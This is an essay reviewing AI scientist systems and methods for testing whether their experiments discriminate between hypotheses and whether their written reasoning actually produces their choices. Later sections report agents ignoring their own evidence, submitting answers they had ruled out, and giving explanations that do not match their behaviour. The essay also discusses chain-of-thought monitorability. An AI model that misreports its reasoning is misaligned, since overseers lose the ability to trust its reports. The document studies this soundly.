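The weight of three passes out of five depends on how often any approved drug would pass. If one in ten would, five approved drugs picked at random would produce three or more passes less than 1 percent of the time, but if three in ten would, the chance would be 16 percent. Testing a random batch of approved drugs in the same way would estimate this rate.

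For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, the system proposed three targets that help control which genes are active. The researchers tested drugs against all three in organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring. Nobody filtered the proposals this time. The three targets still weren't rivals, since scarring could depend on all of them at once, just as several of Adam's candidate genes could code for the same enzyme.

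### The phage satellites

The co-scientist's most disputed success involved no new experiment. Phage satellites are stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One family of satellites builds its own protein shells but must take tails from phages, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. The same satellites are found in several species of bacteria, which is puzzling if each phage tail fits only a few hosts.

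José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found an explanation in the laboratory but had not yet published it. The system received a short briefing with the question and some earlier papers. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the satellites take tails from many different phages and so reach more hosts, as the laboratory had found. Penadés and Costa are co-authors of the Google paper, and Gottweis and colleagues present the match as an independent rediscovery.

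New Scientist raised the main objection in March 2025. The material given to the system included a 2023 paper by the Imperial group whose title says that these satellites steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the group thought that a satellite could only use tails from a phage in the same cell. The group later discovered that it can also pick up tails outside the cell, including tails from phages that infect other species. Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together.

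Both sides can be right about that. The exchange doesn't establish how the system got past the same-cell limit. It may have reasoned that the limit was doubtful, or it may have overlooked it, as New Scientist suggested. The hypothesis would be the same either way. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the system this case and an invented one in which the briefing contains good evidence that the limit is real. A system that overlooks such limits would propose borrowed tails in both cases.

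At most, the case tests whether the system can propose a hypothesis, because the Imperial group had already chosen and run the experiments.

### Robin and the retina

Robin did choose experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. It worked through these steps:

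1. It reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory model and an assay.
2. A language model compared the ten reports in pairs. The winner proposed helping the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, to swallow more of the waste that light-sensing cells shed.
3. Robin read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 drugs and ranked them in another tournament.
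4. People tested the top five and uploaded the measurements.
5. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, analysed them, and Robin proposed a follow-up experiment and more drugs.

One of the first five drugs, Y-27632, increased the cells' uptake. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. The researchers then tested ten drugs from the next round. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The researchers compared the treated cells with cells that received only DMSO, the solvent.

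A rise in uptake with Y-27632 was hardly surprising, because Robin's literature search had found a paper reporting that the drug helps poorly performing cells of this type take up more material. The new step was proposing ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team says it knows of no earlier proposal to use them this way, but adds that the finding isn't a "move-37" moment, a leap like the famous one by a Go-playing program.

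The abstract of the *Nature* paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), adds a second effective compound, KL001, to the findings of the first version. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports a further check in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue rather than from a long-lived laboratory line. Neither compound has yet been through a clinical trial for this disease.

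### Kosmos and the limits of existing data

Kosmos, a later system by some of the same people, runs no laboratory experiments. Given a dataset and a goal, it alternates between literature searches and data analysis for up to 12 hours. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings other scientists had already made.

Kosmos came closer than the other systems to comparing rival explanations. One dataset listed chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which had been cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury. The cooled brains had more of certain nucleotides, the units of RNA and DNA. Cells can make nucleotides by recycling old parts or by building them from scratch. Kosmos found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for building them from scratch, and concluded that the cells were recycling.

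Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data can't distinguish between the rival hypotheses. The data give the amount of each chemical at one moment, while the hypotheses differ in how fast chemicals flow along each route. A bath can stay at the same level with the tap and drain both closed or both open. An experiment that tracked the flow over time would discriminate between the hypotheses, but Kosmos can only analyse the data it receives.

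In another run, Kosmos found that a gene for a flippase, an enzyme that moves fats from one side of a cell membrane to the other, becomes less active with age in a vulnerable group of mouse neurons. It tested its idea that other flippases made up for the loss and found evidence against it, since nine of them had declined too. It then hypothesized that the neurons end up displaying a fat that triggers immune cells to eat them. The researchers saw the same changes in gene activity in another mouse dataset and a similar trend in human brains. Those checks make the pattern more credible, but gene activity is indirect evidence about which fat is on the outside of a neuron.

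Outside scientists judged 79.4 percent of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent for data analysis but only 57.9 percent for interpretation, where a system has to decide between explanations. The interpretation figure is rough, since it matches 11 correct statements out of 19. Mitchener and colleagues say these scores don't measure whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to give an interesting insight. Laboratory tests of one finding, about a protein that may reduce heart scarring, were still under way when the paper came out.

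### Growing materials with Gemini

Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected Google's extended Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor and asked it for a safer way to make an MXene, a type of very thin layered material. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback. The product has layers and shares important structural features with the intended material, but its atomic structure is unconfirmed. The measurements so far fit both the hypothesis that it is the MXene and the hypothesis that it is some other layered solid.

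A related set-up produced recipes for three semiconductor films in minutes, and all three grew at the first attempt. People still loaded the samples, and the crystals were smaller and less even than those from carefully optimised recipes. According to TechFeed, Schmidgall says it is unknown whether the recipes will work in other laboratories.

In the biology part of the study, the system predicted how engineered *E. coli* would swarm at different doses of a chemical that switches on their added genes. Its predictions matched the laboratory's unpublished measurements. These are good forecasts, but like those of the oracle that Krenn and colleagues imagined, they cover only what actually happens.

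The six cases compare as follows:

| | Rivals | Who chose the experiment | Proposed and tested | Comparison | Result that would count against it | Found and repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-scientist, leukaemia | drug works or doesn't | people | 30 shown to experts, 5 tested; then 3 more | TK6 cells | leukaemia cells unaffected | 4 of 8 active; no outside repeat reported |
| Co-scientist, liver | target matters or doesn't | people | 3 targets, all tested | scarred organoids without the drugs | scarring unchanged | 2 of 3 active; no outside repeat reported |
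| Co-scientist, phages | same-cell tails or tails from many phages | people, beforehand | first-ranked hypothesis checked | unpublished laboratory results | laboratory finds another mechanism | match; no new experiment |
| Robin | drug raises uptake or doesn't | Robin, with changes by people | 30 drugs, 5 tested; then 10 more | solvent alone | uptake unchanged | two ROCK blockers worked; later check in primary human cells |
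| Kosmos | sometimes explicit, as with recycling | Kosmos, within the data supplied | 7 discoveries, no bench tests reported | human analyses and other datasets | pattern missing from other data | 3 matched earlier findings; others have partial support |
| Gemini, materials | recipe works or doesn't | Co-Scientist with people | 1 MXene route, 3 films | known structure; optimised recipes | wrong material or no film | MXene unconfirmed; films grew; transfer unknown |

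### Why a confirmed proposal is weak evidence

A test that everyone expects to succeed can't teach much on average. Expected information gain is at most the entropy of the result. If a success has a probability of 95 percent, that entropy is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The information gain reaches 0.29 bits only if the hypotheses completely determine the result. A system that proposes experiments likely to succeed will therefore collect many confirmations but very little information. Nobody published a probability of success for Y-27632 before the test, but the earlier paper must have made success fairly likely.

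A drug can also work for a reason other than the proposed one. Suppose two mechanisms are equally probable, and a drug would succeed 95 percent of the time under the first and 80 percent under the second. A success raises the probability of the first mechanism from 50 percent to only 54 percent, and the expected information gain from testing the drug is 0.04 bits. Anyone judging whether the system understood the disease should care which mechanism is right, even if the patient may not.

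Robin's follow-up experiment shows the problem in real data. It proposed measuring which genes become more active in cells treated with Y-27632. One of them, *ABCA1*, which codes for a pump that moves fats out of the cell, was three times as active as in untreated cells. Both groups had been swallowing particles. Two explanations predict this result:

| | Drug and particles | Drug without particles |
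|---|---|---|
| The drug activates *ABCA1* directly | more active | more active |
| Swallowing more activates *ABCA1* | more active | unchanged |

The reported comparison is the one in the first column, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Ghareeb and colleagues say that more work is needed to learn whether the changes are specific to Y-27632 or follow from anything that makes cells swallow more. Testing KL001 is another way to find out, because it acts on the cell's daily clock and not on ROCK. If KL001 made cells swallow more without increasing *ABCA1* expression, that would be evidence against the second explanation.

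Addressing the mechanism at all counts somewhat in Robin's favor. A broad survey of gene activity is a reasonable way to find hypotheses when few have been proposed, but it isn't evidence of skill at discriminating between them.

Failures would reveal more if each proposal included a plan for interpreting them. When a leukaemia drug has no effect, the proposed mechanism may be wrong, the dose may be too low, or the cell line may not depend on the drug's target. Proposing a second test for each possibility would show much more understanding than finding one more active drug.

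### What only the bench can add

A simulated world contains only what its programmers put there. Laboratory replicas built from real records are better, but Wan and Zhu acknowledge that only a real laboratory gives real results for whatever experiment an agent designs.

A laboratory test first shows whether the proposed experiment can be done. Robin proposed feeding the retinal cells the shed tips of light-sensing cells, but the laboratory used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because they were available. This changes the question slightly, since a drug might make cells swallow any particle more readily without making them better at clearing the waste that matters in the disease. Robin also writes only an outline of each experiment, so people have to fill in the protocol. The earlier version of the abstract credited Robin with the "experimental plans". The *Nature* version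 changes this to "experimental directions", which seems fairer.

Practical problems in the laboratory can also interrupt experiments. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how racks jam, samples spill and ingredients run out at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, and a graduate student gets a message in the middle of the night. The staff once had to fit a machine with a fake finger so that the robots could start it. An agent that treated every missing reading as a negative result would draw false conclusions from such problems.

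Laboratory experiments can also produce results that no one had hypothesized. Robin's first round of hypotheses was about swallowing by cells, and *ABCA1* was found only because the follow-up experiment measured thousands of genes. A simulation can reveal an unexpected cause only if its designer has hidden one in it, as in DiscoverPhysics.

Real error rates are the hardest thing to simulate, since in a simulation someone has to choose the error rate. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. (A later account gives Robin's figure as 1.89.) Both analyses found an increase, but a fourfold disagreement could easily reverse the ranking of two drugs. One source of error is "gating", the choice of which cells to count, and specialists also disagree about how to do it. Robin can run Finch ten times and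 combine the answers, which reduces random variation between runs but doesn't correct a bad gating assumption that all ten share.

Results can be less certain than they look, even when the machines work well. The A-Lab team reported in 2023 that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. *Nature* later published a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The same caution applies to the unconfirmed MXene.

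### A better trial

To find out whether an AI system is good at choosing discriminating experiments, its proposals have to compete with others on the same problems. One trial could run like this:

1. A panel collects problems in which several explanations are still possible. For each one it lists the hypotheses, gives them priors and sets a budget.
2. The AI system, a group of experts and a standard protocol each supply one experiment per problem, with a prediction table. Anyone may add a hypothesis to the list.
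3. An editor rewrites all the proposals in one format.
4. A laboratory runs them in random order without knowing where they came from, and logs every change it has to make.
5. The panel, also blind, updates the probabilities with error rates measured on control samples.

The score is the number of bits by which the results narrow the hypotheses, divided by the cost, and it should be averaged over many problems. When the true hypothesis later becomes known, a better score is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the result raised that hypothesis's probability, so a rise from 1/4 to 1/2 earns 1 bit. An experiment that the laboratory can't carry out scores zero, but the cost of the attempt still counts. Otherwise a system could gain by proposing informative experiments that nobody can do.

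The yeast example shows why the cost has to include more than chemicals. Counting only the price of the chemicals, anthranilate gives about 23 times as much information per unit of cost as indole. If labour and machine time add 200 to the cost of each test, the advantage falls to 2.3 times. If the standard protocol consisted of adding tryptophan, it would give no information, whatever it cost.

Such a trial would be large. Suppose the AI's experiments ruled out all but one hypothesis in 60 percent of problems and the experts' experiments did so in 45 percent. By the usual formula for independent groups, an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 170 problems for each, though giving everyone the same problems should reduce the number. Robin's published rounds covered 15 drug tests for one disease. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues,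 2026) describes each biomedical test as "slow, costly, and partially informative" and calls the evidence for the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

None of the studies of the co-scientist, Robin, Kosmos or Gemini reports a trial of this kind. Some include blind assessments, but of other things. Gottweis and colleagues had experts rate written proposals, and Schmidgall and colleagues had 30 experts review complete AI-generated papers. Si's group came closer by having people carry out human and AI ideas, but its reviewers scored the resulting papers, not how far the experiments had narrowed a set of rival hypotheses. Yeast would be a practical organism for a first trial, because growth tests are cheap, robots can run them in bulk, and the panel could check its scoring against strains with known defects.

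## Whether the stated reasoning produced the choice

A trial like that would show whose experiments narrow the hypotheses most, but not whether the reasons a system gives influenced its choice. Suppose only H2 and H3 remain and a system orders indole, writing that only a strain with a working last enzyme can use it. The reason is correct, but the system may have remembered indole from a textbook and added the reason afterwards. A good experiment can also come with a bad reason, as when a system orders indole but swaps the predictions of H2 and H3.

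Wording alone can satisfy a grader who reads the reasons. A new prompt from Kuroki and colleagues, for instance, raised the marks for prediction without measurably improving accuracy. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning traces from small models doing mathematics. They measured how much each step mattered by restarting the model from that point many times and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to ask, in almost the same words, whether it had made an error. The first check changed nothing, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the correct final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. When Du's group asked language models to pick out the important steps, they did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in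 the measurements allowed.

### Evidence collected and not used

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues report more than 25,000 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks covered eight domains. Some, such as running a molecular simulation, mostly require following a procedure. Others require testing hypotheses. In one of these, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited sample.

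A language model labeled the steps in a sample of 626 traces as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update or commitment. It also linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicts. In 68 percent of traces, the agent collected evidence and didn't use it. The agent revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent of traces.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted an answer it had ruled out in its own reasoning. It was identifying a molecule from its spectra and simulated the spectrum of its candidate, an isopropyl ester. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, explaining that simulations can have errors.

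The researchers also started some agents partway through an earlier successful run, giving them its reasoning and results up to that point. In hypothesis-driven tasks, providing the first one or two steps didn't help. Success rose only when agents received all but the last one or two steps, when most of the work was already done. This is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it may seem, because the opening steps of a successful run are often routine and the researchers didn't test starting points in the middle. Giving agents the late steps of failed runs did more harm, cutting success on these tasks to 12 percent or less.

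The 68 percent figure also needs careful reading. The labelling rules counted every tool output as evidence, even a list of the files in a folder, and one unused output was enough to mark the whole trace. Suppose an agent leaves each output unused with a probability of 5 percent. A run with 5 outputs would then have a 23 percent chance of being marked, and a run with 25 outputs a 72 percent chance. This may be why Claude, the best-performing model, had the worst rate, 81 percent, compared with 77 for GPT-4o and 35 for GPT-OSS. Claude also revised its beliefs after a refutation most often, in 41 percent of traces, compared with 21 and 13. (These figures come from a table in the appendix. The text of the same appendix gives 88 percent unused evidence for both Claude and GPT-4o, and revision rates of only 4 and 1 percent, without explaining the difference.)

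Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, with instructions to mark only what was explicit in the text and leave out anything uncertain. If an agent took a result into account without writing that it had, the result counted as unused. Experts checked 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels, so the labels fit the text well, but this check can't detect reasoning that the agent never wrote down.

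### Does a reliable method need good reasons?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". Some philosophers would disagree. Process reliabilism, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) traces to Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant circumstances. Durán and Formanek have applied the idea to computers. For a reliabilist, unresolved points in a trace don't matter if the answers are usually right.

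The two views disagree about the procedural tasks. In molecular simulation, the best agents scored nearly perfectly on the more guided tasks, although 82 percent of traces from the procedural domains contained evidence the agents didn't use. On the hard tasks, a reliabilist would also reject the results without reading the traces, because when agents repeatedly tried to identify ions or molecules, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5 percent within four to six attempts. The conclusion is therefore well supported for tasks on which the agents were unreliable, but much less so for the others.

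A result can also be justified afterwards. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) draws on Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone arrives at a claim and how others establish that it holds. This approach suits experiment choice, because whether the yeast grows doesn't depend on why the system ordered the plate. The paper also warns that people can't review justifications as fast as AI systems write them, and that the justifications may not reflect how the systems reasoned.

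An examiner still has to consider the reasons, because the examiner wants to know how the choice came about. Reliabilism also doesn't specify which circumstances are relevant, whereas someone who knows why a method works can say where it will stop working. Always buying the cheapest nutrient, for example, is reliable only until H1 is ruled out.

### The right reason in the trace, and the wrong choice

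Studies of newer models have found similar gaps. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked coding agents to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reaches a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted or didn't support.

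In another part of the study, five agents followed a set plan that included challenging their own conclusions. Two of them correctly explained that muons produce some stray light that arrives late. That explanation implies counting only the light from roughly the first nanosecond, where the two particles differ most. Neither agent settled on a window that narrow, so the explanation didn't determine their choice.

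Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) could look for the source of such failures in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* because they had built the simulated organisms themselves. Each organism has 20 genes with invented names and one hidden fault. An agent can raise, lower or block genes, and then has to name the fault and repair the organism. Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the right fault in only 55 percent of them. A change further down the chain can compensate for a fault without revealing it, much as tryptophan rescues the yeast mutant whichever enzyme is missing.

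Across seven models, 24.1 percent of experiments could separate the true fault from a rival that fitted the first observations, compared with 19.2 percent of randomly chosen experiments. Agents still ran at least one such experiment in 91 percent of sessions where one was available, but they named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions.

The researchers then gave all seven models the same records of past sessions. When a record came with two possible faults and the result each one predicted for every experiment, the models picked the correct fault 88 to 100 percent of the time. Without the predictions, they were right 51 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models could find and interpret the decisive result when they had the predictions, but they had trouble working out the predictions themselves. This suggests that agents in the earlier study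 may have left some evidence unused because they couldn't interpret it, which would look the same in a trace as ignoring it. Neither Eulig nor Gogleva and colleagues tested the models released in the second half of 2026.

### Changing the problem to test the reason

A grader cannot tell from a run alone, even with its full trace, whether a system's stated reason produced its answer. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prove this by construction. For any run, there could be two agents that both produce it exactly, one that follows the evidence and one that would have given the same answer whatever the data showed. A grader who sees only that run has to give both agents the same mark.

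The researchers therefore edited the data behind 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, either removing the evidence for the right answer or reversing it so that it supported another option. Agents built on Claude models were 95 percent accurate with the original data and 83 percent with no data. Their score was 41 percent when a correct answer counted only if the agent also reacted to the removal and followed the reversal. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

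A biologist might also distrust data that contradict a textbook, and reporting the conflict would then be sensible. The 41 percent figure may therefore be a little harsh. But when the researchers hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent, so prior knowledge had probably kept some runs from following the data.

The same approach works for choosing experiments. Suppose the rivals are H2 and H3, and the system orders indole because only a strain with a working last enzyme can use it. Besides the three nutrients, let the laboratory offer a more expensive assay that shows whether an extract of the cells can turn indole-glycerol phosphate into tryptophan, which is the last enzyme's whole job. The examiner then changes one thing at a time, starting again from the original problem:

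| Change | What the rivals predict on indole | Choice the reason requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | H2 growth, H3 no growth | indole |
| Swap a rival: H1 replaces H3 | growth under both | anthranilate |
| Reverse a prediction: under H3, the damaged enzyme can still join indole to serine | growth under both | extract assay |
| Make indole uninformative: the only bottle also contains tryptophan | growth under both | extract assay |
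| Irrelevant: the anthranilate bottle also contains tryptophan | H2 growth, H3 no growth | indole |

A system that always orders indole gets two of the five right. One that guesses among the four options gets all five right about once in a thousand attempts. The last row, like an irrelevant change in a matched pair, detects a system that switches whenever the examiner mentions a problem.

If the system stays with indole in the third row, its prediction table can show why. A table that still predicts no growth under H3 means the system didn't work out what the altered enzyme can do, which is the weakness that Gogleva's group found. If the table correctly predicts growth under both rivals and the system orders indole anyway, its stated reason didn't produce the choice.

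Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 responses per version to test explanations of odd behaviour. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. One explanation was that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another model predict the effect of such changes.

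### How much a reasoning trace reveals

A system that passes all five versions has shown that its choice depends on what the rival hypotheses predict, but it may still have settled on indole before writing anything. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted the model gpt-oss-20b at many points as it reasoned about its next move in a small maze, and made it choose immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. Where the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled before that decision appeared, typically more than 500 tokens earlier. But the text still affected the choice. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow that reasoning.

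Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested single steps in chains of simple look-ups. They replaced the model's internal activity at a stated step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. In Qwen3-4B, a small model, the final answer changed to the one the new step implied 77 percent of the time. Editing the written text instead changed the answer this way 88 percent of the time, so the easier test overstated how much the stated steps mattered.

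An accurate description of how a model decides is useful even if the description played no part in the decision. Researchers used to test accuracy by planting a hint in the question and checking whether models that followed it said so. Anthropic found in 2025 that models often didn't, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a disclosure rate below 20 percent for reasoning models. The test has since lost its value because the strongest models now mostly ignore such hints.

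Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose a replacement in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Other models predict how the model under test will answer a related question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. If, for example, they are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation has closed 30 percent of the gap to perfect prediction. Across 18 models, explanations closed between 11 and 36.5 percent of the gap, and reasoning traces also improved prediction. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer. But they could still mislead, as when GPT-5.2 explained a moral decision by saying that it avoids actively causing harm, then chose to cause harm when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved.

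Outsiders have little evidence on this question for the newest systems. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of this kind, each in its own way, but no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests treating a trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), as a scratchpad for work a model can't easily do without writing it out, rather than as a story about its reasoning. If so, traces should matter more on harder problems. Du and colleagues found that on the hardest competition mathematics, nearly every trace had at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, and fewer traces did on easier problems. But in the smallest model that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested, the share of stated steps that the answer depended on fell from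 68 to 30 percent as the chains grew from two steps to six. Choosing among three nutrients on a textbook pathway is probably easy enough for a strong model to do before it writes anything, so an examiner who wants to learn from the trace should use a longer, invented pathway.
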